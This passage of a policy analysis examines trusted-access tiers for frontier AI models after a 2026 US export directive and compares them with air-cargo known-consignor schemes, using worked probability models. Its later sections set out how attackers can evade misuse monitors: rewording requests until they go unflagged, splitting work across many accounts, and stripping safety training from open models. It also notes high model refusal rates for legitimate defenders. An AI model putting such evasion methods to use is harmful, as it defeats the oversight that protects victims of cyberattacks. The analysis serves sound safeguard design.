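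Lawyers also doubt that letting a customer use a model over the internet counts as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside its rules if no technology or source code was transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Fable users are in much the same position, because they see only the model's answers, not its weights (the numbers that make up the model).

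The government could reply that customers can extract much of a model's ability by distillation, as Anthropic itself had complained. The essay argues that this is unconvincing because the rules do not count giving a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. He thinks some individual answers could count as controlled technology, for instance if they contained what someone needed to develop tools for cyberattacks. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models, not particular answers.

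Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive set aside. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never rule on the main point.

### How access returned

Access came back in two steps:

| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
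| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 US institutions named in an annex to a second letter |
| 1 July | The general public | Approved US organisations, with talks continuing about other partners |

In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for these trusted partners. He also exempted the foreign employees of the listed institutions and of Anthropic. Access now depended more on whether a user's employer was on the government's list than on the user's nationality. A Canadian employee of a listed American company could use Mythos 5 again, but a Canadian security firm that Anthropic had vetted could not.

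On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, ending the licence requirement, but Anthropic did not regain sole control of its customer list. It was still coordinating with the government on when other Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad, could return to Mythos 5.

Anthropic's concessions included a classifier that blocks more than 99 per cent of attempts to use the technique Amazon reported. The company also promised designated officials earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant bypasses, and computing power for government tests. Researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. That assessment is hard to reconcile with the alarm of 12 June, unless the government was mainly concerned about who the customers were.

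### Who decides now

The companies still decide alone whom to admit to most trusted tiers. OpenAI chooses Daybreak's members, and Anthropic chooses who gets Defense Access and Red Team Access. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access, Anthropic's highest cyber tier.

The government also has a say in who gets new models first. On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request to a small group of partners whose names the company had shared with officials. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI launched the model more widely after the administration gave its approval in July.

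Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August and kept it secret. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reported that it covers only closed models, which customers use through the developer, and that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the government's 30-day review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who uses it. These custody rules are strict, but they apply before release. Axios found it unclear who would qualify as a trusted partner afterwards, or whether foreign governments could.

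Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that even companies at the White House presentation could not scan or photograph the final text and were more or less working from memory. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller AI developers had to guess at the thresholds and the list of partners. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked whether it might prevent developers from sharing models with other governments.

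The executive order gives an organisation left off a list no appeal. It also provides no outside audit of how officials and developers choose partners, and one of its closing clauses denies anyone an enforceable right under it. The companies are somewhat more open. Anthropic publishes the factors it considers and lets rejected firms reapply, but OpenAI's support staff cannot overrule a rejection. Neither company seems to have published an independent audit of its admissions. By contrast, a British known consignor gets notice of a proposed removal and 28 days to respond.

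### The case for and against

The government's defenders point first to speed. BIS can issue an is-informed letter at once, without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that these letters, unlike licence applications, do not need formal sign-off from other departments. A Commerce spokesman defended the process to Semafor, stressing that the department had dealt with the matter in two weeks.

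The other argument is that officials know things companies do not. An AI company can check a customer's registration and certificates, but it cannot read classified reports about the customer's ties to a foreign intelligence service. Such information could matter in decisions like the South Korean case, if the reports about it are right. In 2010, too, an informer rather than routine checks exposed the parcel bombs from Yemen.

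Secret information can justify withholding the reason for a particular refusal, but it is a poor reason to withhold the general criteria. For example, European cargo authorities keep only the completed checklists for known consignors secret. In any case, the evidence about the Fable 5 bypass came from Amazon's researchers, and Anthropic was able to review it.

The need for speed is a good argument for a temporary stop, but a weaker one for the way this stop worked. Anthropic could not separate the risky customers from the rest in an evening, so the order cut off other customers too. Reuters reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from large firms such as Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions.

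Critics on the left and right say the result amounts to licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, calls the June executive order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The left-leaning Center for American Progress worries that a president could secretly give one political party early access and deny it to the other. It offers no evidence that this has happened, and it accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model. It proposes that Congress grant that power temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

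Kessler's testimony gave these critics some support. Asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Leicht is milder in *Locked Down*, calling the decisions hurried and "neither Machiavellian nor malicious". Hurried decisions can still set precedents, and a company that has seen Anthropic's models disappear for 18 days will probably cooperate.

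Leaving everything to the companies has its own critics. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that there are good reasons for tiers but asks who sets them, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are excluded. A handful of companies can decide which defenders get the best tools, and a defender they reject may be protecting a hospital just as important as one protected by a defender they accept. RUSI also points out that being a trusted partner of the government can be worth money to a developer, which gives it a reason not to argue with the government.

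For users abroad, it makes little difference whether a company or the US government makes the decision, since both are American. They learned from the June order that they could lose a model overnight for reasons unrelated to their conduct. RUSI expects this to push countries towards building their own models or using open ones, including Chinese models that the US government can't switch off. That would weaken the security case for the restrictions, because a defender or attacker who runs an open model on their own machines faces no customer check.

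Anthropic accepts a government veto but wants it set out in statute, with a transparent process grounded in technical facts. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks. Several critics of the US government are asking for much the same thing on this point.

### Legal duties to verify customers

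Neither the executive order nor the demand in Lutnick's letter expressly required AI companies to verify their customers' identities. But a company that needs a licence to serve foreigners has to know which of its users are foreign. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to establish users' nationality. By late June, according to HSF Kramer, Anthropic had changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality.

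Ordinary export law may already create a similar indirect duty. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that a developer is probably the exporter when its model gives a foreign user controlled technical information, such as part of a missile guidance design. Civil liability is strict, so a user's deception would not automatically excuse the developer. Whether the developer needs a licence depends on the recipient's nationality and location, and users can misstate both. Export control agencies have not issued authoritative guidance on this, so the duty still rests on an interpretation of existing rules.

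In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled American technology. Such access, including through cloud services, had long been a gap in export controls. The bill was still before Congress at the end of June, and it would not itself require every AI company to identify its customers.

Companies can check nationality, so they could enforce the June order fairly well with passports alone. But a passport doesn't show how someone will use a model, so a company following the order would turn away a Canadian who repairs hospital networks and admit an American who breaks into them.

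## A worked model of when a trusted tier lowers risk

A scheme that relies on a poor test, such as nationality, can leave people less safe than having no scheme, because inspectors pay less attention to whoever passes. A small cargo example, in which all the numbers are invented, shows how good the test has to be.

### One bomb and 30,000 inspections

Suppose an airport handles 100,000 consignments, and an attacker has hidden a bomb in one of them. Staff have time to inspect 30,000. If they inspect the one with the bomb, they have a 90 per cent chance of finding it. The attacker knows how the system works but not which consignments staff will inspect.

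If staff pick at random, they find the bomb with probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the attacker succeeds 73 per cent of the time.

Now the airport gives 80,000 of the consignments trusted status. Staff inspect all 20,000 unknown consignments and a random 10,000 of the trusted ones. A bomb in an unknown consignment gets through with probability 0.1, because inspection misses 10 per cent of bombs. A trusted consignment has a one-in-eight chance of inspection, so a bomb inside it gets through with probability 1 − 0.125 × 0.9 = 0.8875.

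Let q be the attacker's chance of gaining trusted status. If the attacker must choose one route, and a refusal ends the plot, the best chance of success is:

max(0.10, q × 0.8875)

The last column below drops the assumption about refusals. A refused attacker can instead send the bomb as an unknown shipper, so the formula becomes q × 0.8875 + (1 − q) × 0.10.

| Chance of gaining trusted status (q) | Success if a refusal ends the plot | Success if a refused attacker can still ship |
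|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 49% |
| 0.8 | 71% | 73% |
| 1 | 89% | 89% |

The scheme stops helping when q reaches about 0.82, or 0.80 with the fallback, so a check that lets in half of all attackers still beats random inspection. It works because trusted status frees many inspectors to check unknown shippers' consignments. If only 20,000 consignments qualified, even a perfect check on shippers would achieve little, because staff could put all 30,000 inspections into the other 80,000 and a bomb there would still get through 66 per cent of the time.

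The value of q has to cover every way of getting trusted status, including bribing an approved shipper or slipping something into its goods. An attacker who can reliably do either has a q close to 1, however strict the application process is.

### Why repeated applications matter

If an attacker can apply n times, and each application is a fresh draw with the same odds, the chance of getting in at least once is:

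q_n = 1 − (1 − q)^n

With q = 0.1, ten tries give a 65 per cent chance of admission and a 58 per cent chance of success. After seventeen tries, the chance of success reaches 74 per cent, and the airport would do slightly better by abolishing the scheme and picking boxes at random. A check ten times as strict, with q = 0.01, only delays that point until the 173rd try.

Retries are much less useful when a failure has consequences for the attacker. Suppose each refusal has a one-in-five chance of leading to an investigation that ends the plot. An attacker who can apply any number of times, and keeps applying until admitted or stopped, gets in 36 per cent of the time and succeeds 32 per cent of the time. An application fee is a weaker deterrent, since a well-funded group can pay it more easily than a small honest firm can.

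The formula also assumes that the examiner doesn't remember earlier attempts. If the examiner keeps a record of refused names, addresses and payment cards, the attacker needs a new identity for each try. With Anthropic's seven-day wait after a rejection, seventeen applications would take at least sixteen weeks. The odds may change between tries, depending on what the reviewers remember and what the applicant learns from each refusal. The 2024 business relationship test had no such obstacle, because a sender could open several accounts and wait.

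Random checks on trusted customers limit the damage once an attacker has got into the trusted tier. With q = 0.5, the best use of the 30,000 inspections is to move about 6,800 of them from unknown boxes to trusted ones, which lowers the attacker's chance of success from 44 to 41 per cent. That is a small gain against one bomb, but random checks are more effective against a smuggler who needs to get twenty boxes through. Even the original one-in-eight checks would catch at least one of the twenty 91 per cent of the time.

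### Carnival Booth

Attackers can also learn about a system by using it. *Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002), a paper written for an MIT course, examined a US system called CAPS, which scored airline passengers on their ticket purchases and selected the highest scorers for a closer search. The profile was secret, but passengers could tell they had been selected when staff unpacked their bags. A terrorist group could send members on harmless trips until it found someone who was consistently not selected, and then give that person the bomb.

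In the paper's example, staff can closely search 8 per cent of passengers. A close search catches a terrorist 75 per cent of the time and ordinary screening 25 per cent, both arbitrary rates. If staff choose all 8 per cent at random, they catch 0.08 × 0.75 + 0.92 × 0.25, or 29 per cent of terrorists. If they instead choose 6 per cent by profile and 2 per cent at random, a terrorist who never fits the profile has only a 2 per cent chance of a close search, and staff catch 26 per cent of such terrorists. The paper reports a gap of four percentage points, but its figures give three.

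That result assumes unlimited test trips. To find out how many a group would need, Chakrabarti and Strauss simulated 7,000 attacks for each number of trips, under several assumptions about how well the scores separated terrorists from everyone else. After four trips without a flag, the profile did worse than random selection, and after six it was useless. This held even when terrorists averaged 70 out of 100 and other passengers averaged 20.

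The gap of three points is small, and the main effect of probing is to remove a benefit the profile might have had. By the same formula, a profile that flagged half of all terrorists would raise the share caught to 51 per cent. Better ordinary screening is harder to get around, because no number of test trips would help an attacker avoid it. If ordinary screening caught 40 per cent rather than 25, the total share caught under random selection would be 42.8 per cent.

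The argument depends on having many recruits whose scores are unrelated. *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?* (Martonosi and Barnett, 2006) questions this, since intelligence services may notice that the recruits know each other. The paper also points out that a test trip can lead a terrorist to call off an attack. In its example, the system flags a lone terrorist 60 per cent of the time. He would succeed 15 per cent of the time if flagged and 80 per cent if not, and he will not attack if he thinks his chance of success is below 25 per cent. If he attacks without a test trip, he succeeds 41 per cent of the time. If he tests first, he gives up whenever the system flags him, so his overall chance of success falls to 0.4 × 0.8, or 32 per cent.

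That response works well against a lone attacker, but much less well if the attacker has an accomplice. If two people with unrelated scores both take test trips, at least one avoids being flagged 64 per cent of the time, and the chance of success rises to 51 per cent. The risk therefore depends heavily on how many separate people or identities an attacker can supply.

Martonosi and Barnett also found that improving the screening everybody undergoes would probably help more than improving the profile or the extra searches by the same amount. They admitted that their inputs were rough guesses. Their conclusion still agrees with the recommendation in *Carnival Booth*, although the two papers disagree about probing.

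### Trusted travellers

*Assessing the Security Benefits of a Trusted Traveler Program* (Jackson, Chan and LaTourrette, 2011), a RAND working paper that appeared in a journal in 2012, models a scheme much closer to a trusted tier. Travellers apply, go through a background check and then get lighter screening. The airport puts the time this saves into screening everyone else.

In the model, travellers make 625 million trips a year, 100 of them by attackers. Ordinary screening stops 80 per cent of attackers, so 20 get through without a trusted-traveller scheme. The total screening effort is fixed. More effort finds more weapons, but with diminishing returns. The chance of detection is 1 − e^(−r), where r is the effort per person. The airport can cut screening for trusted travellers by at most 75 per cent, because somebody might threaten or trick an honest traveller into carrying a weapon. The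 background check rejects 70 per cent of attackers who apply and 20 per cent of honest applicants. Rejected attackers return to the ordinary line without penalty.

The table gives the number of attackers, out of 100, who get through if the airport chooses the best possible level of screening for trusted travellers:

| Share of public trips whose travellers apply | No attackers apply | A quarter apply | Half apply | All apply |
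|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 25% | 14.8 | 18.5 | 19.8 | 20.0 |
| 50% | 8.9 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 19.6 |

The scheme can more than halve the number of attackers who get through, but only if half the public applies and attackers don't. With few members it does almost nothing, for the same reason as in the cargo example. A background check that rejects 90 per cent of attackers lowers the bottom right-hand figure from 19.6 to 13.3.

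These results overstate the scheme's benefit, because a real airport does not know what share of attackers will apply and so cannot choose the best level of screening. If an airport made the full 75 per cent cut and all the attackers then applied, the study's formula gives about 26 getting through, compared with 20 under no scheme. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend designs that help across a wide range of attacker behaviour, rather than ones that depend on a precise guess.

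The paper also discusses people who turn to terrorism after passing the check. It suggests rechecking members once or twice a year at unpredictable times, although this could double or triple the cost per member. In-person interviews and the risk of arrest might keep attackers from applying. In simulations, even a modest deterrent effect on other applicants made a much larger difference than the small direct effect of removing arrested attackers.

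The TSA built such a programme, PreCheck. *Security Analysis of TSA PreCheck* (2016) estimates a much smaller effect: PreCheck improves risk reduction by up to about 1 per cent under most realistic assumptions and worsens it by about 0.1 per cent under the worst. If that is right, the main benefits of PreCheck are shorter queues and lower costs.

### What changes with AI

An AI provider's classifiers can already check every request, so trusting some customers frees little except human reviewers' time. In cargo and passenger screening, freed capacity is the main source of the gain from trusting some customers. Without that gain, whether a trusted tier lowers risk depends on what the provider would otherwise do. A tier that turns some attackers away lowers risk if the provider would otherwise answer everybody's dual-use requests, but it gives attackers an extra route if the provider would otherwise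 refuse them all.

OpenAI's completion rates for its hardest cyber requests were 1.5 per cent with standard access to GPT-5.6 Sol and 95 per cent with Red access to GPT-5.6-Cyber. If these were an attacker's chances of success, the best chance would be max(0.015, q × 0.95), and applying would be the better route whenever q exceeded about 1.6 per cent. The true threshold is probably higher, because a persistent attacker would get round the standard safeguards more than 1.5 per cent of the time. The calculation also leaves out the work honest defenders do with their access, which is the reason for having the tier.

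Few checks on customers will keep q below 2 per cent, so much depends on catching an impostor after admission. AI providers have an advantage here. One parcel can destroy an aircraft, but some misuse needs help at many steps, and each request gives the provider another chance to notice. Suppose a project takes 300 requests, and a monitor has only a 1 per cent chance of flagging each one. If those chances are independent, the probability of at least one flag is:

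1 − (1 − 0.01)^300 ≈ 0.95

This is the same formula as for repeated applications, but now the repetition helps the defender.

### Whether the chances are independent

Independence is a strong assumption. A monitor that misses an attacker's first request may also miss the rest, perhaps because the attacker has found a wording it does not detect. Suppose the monitor never flags half of all attackers for this reason, and flags 2 per cent of requests from the other half. The average flag rate is still 1 per cent per request, but after 300 requests each, the monitor has flagged only about half the attackers. A thousand more requests would hardly change that.

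A provider that blocks a request usually tells the user, so attackers can search for a wording that the monitor doesn't flag, much as the terrorists in *Carnival Booth* looked for a member who wasn't flagged. Unpredictable human review of a few sessions would help, because a reviewer may recognise what the monitor cannot.

One per cent may be far too pessimistic for openly harmful requests. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity while the model runs. When set to flag at most 5 per cent of harmless sessions, the classifier caught 93.1 per cent of harmful passages. But an AI judge had labelled the passages, and it left a passage unlabelled if its answers to a series of policy questions did not all lead to the same verdict. The 93.1 per cent therefore applies to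 fairly clear cases, and a patient attacker would try to keep their requests unclear.

### Splitting the work

An attacker can also spread the 300 requests over 30 accounts, with ten requests each. The chance of at least one flag across all 30 is still 95 per cent, but each account has less than a 10 per cent chance of being flagged. If the provider cannot connect the accounts, the attacker loses only the flagged account and can keep using the rest.

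Splitting requests across accounts helps even more if the provider investigates an account only after, say, three flags. A single account that sends all 300 requests reaches three flags 58 per cent of the time. If the requests are split across 30 accounts, the chance that any account reaches three flags is about 0.3 per cent.

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) acknowledges that its account-level defence works only if the provider can tie an attacker's activity to a stable identity. The reseller networks that Anthropic exposed offered no such identity.

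Vetting is useful here because it makes accounts harder to replace. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring this difficulty in time. Testers try to get forbidden answers from a model. When the developer would have banned a tester, it lets them continue but adds time to their score. A second team works out how much time to add by trying to get round the identity checks. The developer then compares the total with the time amateur attackers are likely to be willing to spend.

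In the example of 300 requests, suppose the attacker sends ten a day, the provider bans an account after one flag, and the attacker uses one account at a time. Sending the requests takes 30 days and leads to about three bans. If a new account takes an hour to open, the bans delay the project by only about three hours. If the attacker needs a month to set up another company that can pass the checks, the project takes about four months in total.

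The method assumes that attacks are independent of each other and that attackers ask for the same things in the same order as they would without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues say that some of their assumptions are false but that a developer can choose cautious values. They model amateurs with less than $30,000, which fits a lone attacker much better than a state-backed group with a front company.

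### When one answer is enough

Clymer and colleagues warn that their argument is hard to make where a small number of requests can cause great harm. A working exploit for a widely used program might be such a case. If the attacker needs only one answer, a monitor with a 1 per cent chance of detecting it will almost always miss it. The monitor also has to detect the answer before it reaches the attacker, because a later ban does not take the exploit back.

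Repeated attempts favour the attacker. Even if a classifier blocks 95 per cent of harmful requests, an attacker with fourteen independent tries has a 51 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. If the provider bans the customer after the first blocked request and the customer cannot easily return, the chance stays at 5 per cent. But such a ban would be impractical for penetration testers, whose legitimate requests can look suspicious.

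### False alarms

The monitoring formula applies to honest customers too. Suppose a provider has 10,000 customers, ten of them attackers, and each customer sends 300 requests. The monitor flags 1 per cent of an attacker's requests and 0.1 per cent of an honest customer's. The monitor will flag nine or ten of the attackers at least once, along with about 2,600 honest customers. A reviewer who picks a flagged customer at random will find an attacker about once in 270 cases.

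*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports similar ratios in a related field, the detection of AI agents that an outsider has taken over. When 2 per cent of sessions were attacks, one detector with a good overall accuracy score gave 12.2 false alerts for every true one. The paper calculates that if 0.1 per cent of sessions were attacks, 0.4 per cent of that detector's alerts would be correct. The type of harmless session also mattered. With attacks at 2 per cent, 11.7 per cent of alerts were correct when the other sessions were ordinary, and 3.9 per cent when they were all harder to tell from attacks.

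In a trusted tier for security work, much of the honest activity is hard to tell from an attack, because honest members write exploits and test stolen passwords for a living. A provider can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for a flag, but it will catch fewer attackers. Anthropic accepted more false alarms on the public version of Fable 5, but doing the same in a trusted tier would block the work customers joined to do.

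Good vetting makes the reviewers' task even more tedious. If vetting kept out nine of the ten attackers in the example, the monitor would still flag as many honest customers as before, and reviewers would examine about 2,700 of them for each attacker they found.

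## What carries over from air cargo to AI access and what does not

The UK has had known consignors for more than 20 years, according to the Civil Aviation Authority, while OpenAI and Anthropic opened their first tiers for security work in 2026. Cargo officials have therefore had far longer to learn how such schemes fail. Most of their lessons about checking organisations are useful to AI companies, but their lessons about checking goods are less useful because a request to a model is harder to judge than a parcel.

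The table compares the two systems as they stood in early December 2026. The last column is a judgement.

| Function | Air cargo | AI access | Does the cargo practice carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry vetting | Security programme and background checks | Identity or business check, plus evidence of security work in some tiers | Yes |
| Inspection of premises | An official or validator visits the site | The customer attests to its own controls | Yes, but AI companies have not adopted it |
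| Chain of custody | Seals, locked vehicles, checks on drivers | Security keys, short-lived credentials, approved networks | Partly |
| Intermediaries | Regulated agents screen what unknown senders bring | Resale banned; work for clients needs separate approval | Partly |
| Default for unknown customers | Screening, then usually a flight | Refusal, or an answer from a weaker model | Poorly |
| Renewal | Approval expires after at most five years in the EU and 18 months in the UK for known consignors | Continuous monitoring, no published expiry date | Yes |
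| Revocation | Formal withdrawal; British firms get 28 days to respond | Immediate, at the company's discretion | Yes, especially the right to respond |
| Outside audit | Government auditors publish their findings | No published audit of admissions | Yes |
| Mutual recognition | The UK may accept EU validation reports | Each company vets for itself | Yes, for evidence rather than decisions |

### Checking organisations

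The widest gap is in inspection, because Anthropic relies on applicants' own statements about their security controls. An inspector could test those claims by checking device records and personnel files, and by trying to reach a blocked site from an employee's machine. A visit would show how easily an outsider or a careless employee could use the firm's access, though not whether the owners are honest. Ease of access matters because one contractor's login was reportedly enough to let a group of strangers use Mythos Preview.

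Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's main help page gives a date by which an approved customer must qualify again. Constant monitoring of requests, which the companies could offer in reply, is better than a yearly visit but can miss changes in who the customer is. A testing firm can change hands, or lose all its certified testers, while its traffic looks the same. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out that banks treat a change in an account's ownership as a warning sign. A yearly confirmation of owners, staff and certificates would cover this gap at little cost.

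AI companies can withdraw access much faster than cargo authorities withdraw status. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or end a customer's access at any time, in its "sole discretion", if it sees activity that violates its policies. Speed matters when a customer may be attacking someone, so the company could suspend access at once. To be fair to the customer, it could then explain the general reason and give them a fixed period to respond.

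Outside audits have a strong record in cargo. Much of what the public knows about weaknesses in the American system comes from government auditors, who found, for example, that airlines often failed to deal properly with shipments flagged as high risk. The case for such audits may be even stronger in AI, because an airline that loads a bomb loses its own aircraft, while most of the harm from a misused model falls on people with no connection to the provider. Lawsuits and bad publicity give AI companies some reason to be careful, but outsiders can't learn from either how well the admission checks work.

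A testing firm that wants both OpenAI's and Anthropic's restricted models has to satisfy each company separately. Anthropic's approval does not carry over even between accounts held by the same customer. AI companies could accept each other's evidence when it meets their own requirements and still make their own decisions, as the UK Civil Aviation Authority does with EU validation reports.

Chain of custody carries over less completely. Security keys and short-lived credentials serve roughly the same purpose as seals and locked vehicles. But a regulated agent that learns a box was left unguarded can screen it before the flight, while an AI company that learns a login was shared can block further requests but cannot retrieve the answers it has already sent. A security firm acting as an intermediary faces a related problem, because it has no equivalent of the forwarder's X-ray machine.

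### What the status buys

A British known consignor that loses its status can still send its goods by air, with some delay and expense, because the status only reduces the checks on its goods, and unknown senders may also ship goods that somebody has screened. A testing firm that loses Red Team Access loses the capability that came with it, because the provider refuses that capability to unknown users.

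Wrongly rejecting an honest applicant does more harm in AI access than in air cargo. A rejected manufacturer loses some time on each shipment, while a rejected researcher may be unable to do the work at all. Yet the cargo system protects applicants better. British applicants can read the rules in advance, and EU authorities must tell a company why it failed.

It also makes the status more valuable to attackers. Someone who becomes a known consignor by fraud still has to build the bomb, while an attacker who gets into an AI company's most permissive tier gets help making the weapon. This is partly why, in the worked model, an airport could benefit from a check that admits half of all attackers, but a trusted tier that replaces a strict refusal needs a far better check.

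The applicants differ too. Known consignor status mostly attracts businesses with a regular flow of goods and staff to manage it. Everyone who needs a restricted AI capability has to apply, including students, volunteers who maintain free software and people between jobs. Many of them are honest but have very little paperwork.

Air cargo rules sometimes exclude unknown senders too. American passenger flights do not carry cargo from unknown shippers, and the EU also relies on the sender's identity when scanners and dogs cannot check a sealed container. But senders excluded by these rules can usually send their goods by ship or lorry instead.

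AI companies also allow unknown users to do some security work. Anthropic tells applicants that they need no special access to review code, patch known problems or sort security alerts, and OpenAI lists similar work for ordinary accounts. A hospital's IT department may never need more. But filters also block work they should allow. In August, Axios reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Known consignor status is optional for most exporters because ordinary screening works well enough for them. A trusted tier would be less of a burden if ordinary access worked as well for routine defence.

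### Parcels and requests

Unlike the danger of a bomb, the danger of a request to an AI model may depend on who sends it and why. In practice the difference is a little smaller, since inspecting cargo doesn't always reveal the danger either. Searchers and X-ray operators missed real devices in 2010 and 2024. More importantly, an AI provider can sometimes check the relevant facts without knowing the user's intentions. In security testing, much depends on whether the system's owner has agreed to the test. Website owners already prove to other online services that they control a site by placing a code on it, and an AI company could ask for similar proof before its model attacks a live address.

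That check would stop a customer from naming a stranger's server as a permitted target. It would be much less useful against exploits for widely used software, because an attacker can develop one on their own machine and then use it elsewhere.

Biology offers no website to verify, but DNA synthesis is a closer precedent than air cargo. Most leading companies that make DNA to order compare each order with lists of dangerous sequences, and staff review near matches by hand. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that American guidance also recommends verifying that the customer is "a legitimate member of the scientific community". Screening the order identifies the cases where the customer's identity matters, and a safety classifier can do the same for a trusted tier. A classifier cannot detect a legitimate scientist's bad intentions, however, so some of the difference between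 air cargo and AI access remains.

Unlike a parcel, a model's output can be copied, so someone who obtains an exploit can sell it to many people. Distillation can also copy parts of the model itself, though the Google DeepMind paper suggests that refusals could limit how much dangerous ability distillation transfers. A trusted tier relaxes some of those refusals, so it needs to limit unusually heavy use, even by approved customers.

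Even so, many outputs lose value over time. An exploit stops working on patched machines. Losing access halfway also sets back an attacker who relies on a model throughout a long break-in. Knowledge about pathogens does not expire the same way, which is a good reason to admit people to biology tiers more cautiously.

AI providers can check every request a customer makes, but this advantage over cargo screeners shrinks for customers with zero data retention. OpenAI's existing checks for these customers examine each interaction separately (OpenAI, *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026), so they can miss misuse that is only apparent across several.

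OpenAI's answer is Private Safety Processing, which keeps the content on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an alternative in which it stores the content under encryption keys the customer controls. If automated systems find a pattern across related requests, the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act. A customer who disagrees can show OpenAI the content and appeal.

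Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar plan, in which the customer's own staff will investigate any flags. OpenAI's design looks stronger against a dishonest customer because OpenAI also gets a signal, whereas Anthropic's announcement does not specify what Anthropic will receive. But that signal, a category and a severity, is weak evidence about a customer whose legitimate job is to write exploits.

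The hardest difference to address is that an attacker refused by an AI company may still be able to harm the intended victim using another model. When an airline refuses a suspicious parcel, the aircraft is safe even if the sender then puts the parcel on a lorry. But a refused AI user can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the files needed to run it, so the intended victim may be no safer. No one can rely on that model's safeguards either. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites researchers who removed the safety training from one large open-weight model with less than $200 of computing power. Once somebody has a copy, the developer cannot monitor it, update it or take it back.

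While open models are weaker than restricted ones, restricting access can still give defenders in a trusted tier time to repair flaws before attackers get the same ability. This was Anthropic's reason for Project Glasswing. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, suggests making a capability more widely available once society has adapted to it. If that is right, AI companies should regularly review which capabilities they restrict as well as which customers they trust. As the gap between restricted and open models narrows, refusing a customer achieves less, and refusing an honest researcher may send them to a model that nobody monitors.

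### What researchers have proposed

Researchers suggested several forms of restricted access before OpenAI and Anthropic built their tiers. The proposals differ mainly in who checks applicants and what successful applicants get.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes checking customers before a model exists. The US government would require companies that rent out computing power to verify anyone who wants enough of it to train a leading model, with a first threshold at about the amount used for GPT-4. The provider would find out who really owns and controls the customer, report high-risk cases to the government, and keep records of whom it served and whom it turned away. It could tell which customers reach the threshold without reading their data, because it already counts hours of chip use for billing.

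This gives a trusted tier a check on people who respond to a refusal by training a powerful model of their own. It would not stop somebody from misusing an existing model, a question the two researchers deliberately left aside, and it would not affect anyone who runs a published model on modest hardware.

The paper's history of banking also carries a warning about enforcement. American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules for large cash transactions between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston, but customers became more evasive, and some split large sums into payments below the $10,000 threshold. An attacker can similarly split a project across several AI accounts.

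Google DeepMind's proposal puts the AI developer in charge and adds ongoing checks after a customer is admitted. The developer would compare the customer's requests with their stated purpose and look for sudden changes in usage. It could also examine an applicant's earlier requests before granting access. Past requests are probably harder to fake convincingly than a statement of purpose, although a patient attacker can build up a harmless record, as a parcel sender can.

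*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also describes two ways to separate users. In one, everybody uses the same model, and the system checks a user's permission only when it detects a dual-use request. In the other, the public model lacks the dangerous capability, and approved users get a fuller version through a separate, secured connection. The first lets more people benefit from the best system, while the second gives an intruder less to unlock. However, researchers dispute whether current methods remove a capability or just hide it.

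Wybitul's 2025 proposal specifies what each approval covers. Experts divide a field into categories of knowledge and attach a credential to each, so a user certified to handle pathogens could get answers about viruses but not about hacking. If a provider asks for credentials only where it would otherwise refuse, honest users lose nothing, because those who dislike the check get the same refusal as before. They are worse off when the provider starts to demand credentials for questions it used to answer. Some dangerous projects may also rely only on knowledge that harmless work needs, in which case no set of categories will separate the two cleanly.

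*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares KYC for AI with the rules for hazardous biological materials, which require users to justify their need and get authorisation. It also proposes letting companies cut off users who try to get round safeguards. That rule works better for the general public than for security researchers, some of whom test safeguards as part of their job.

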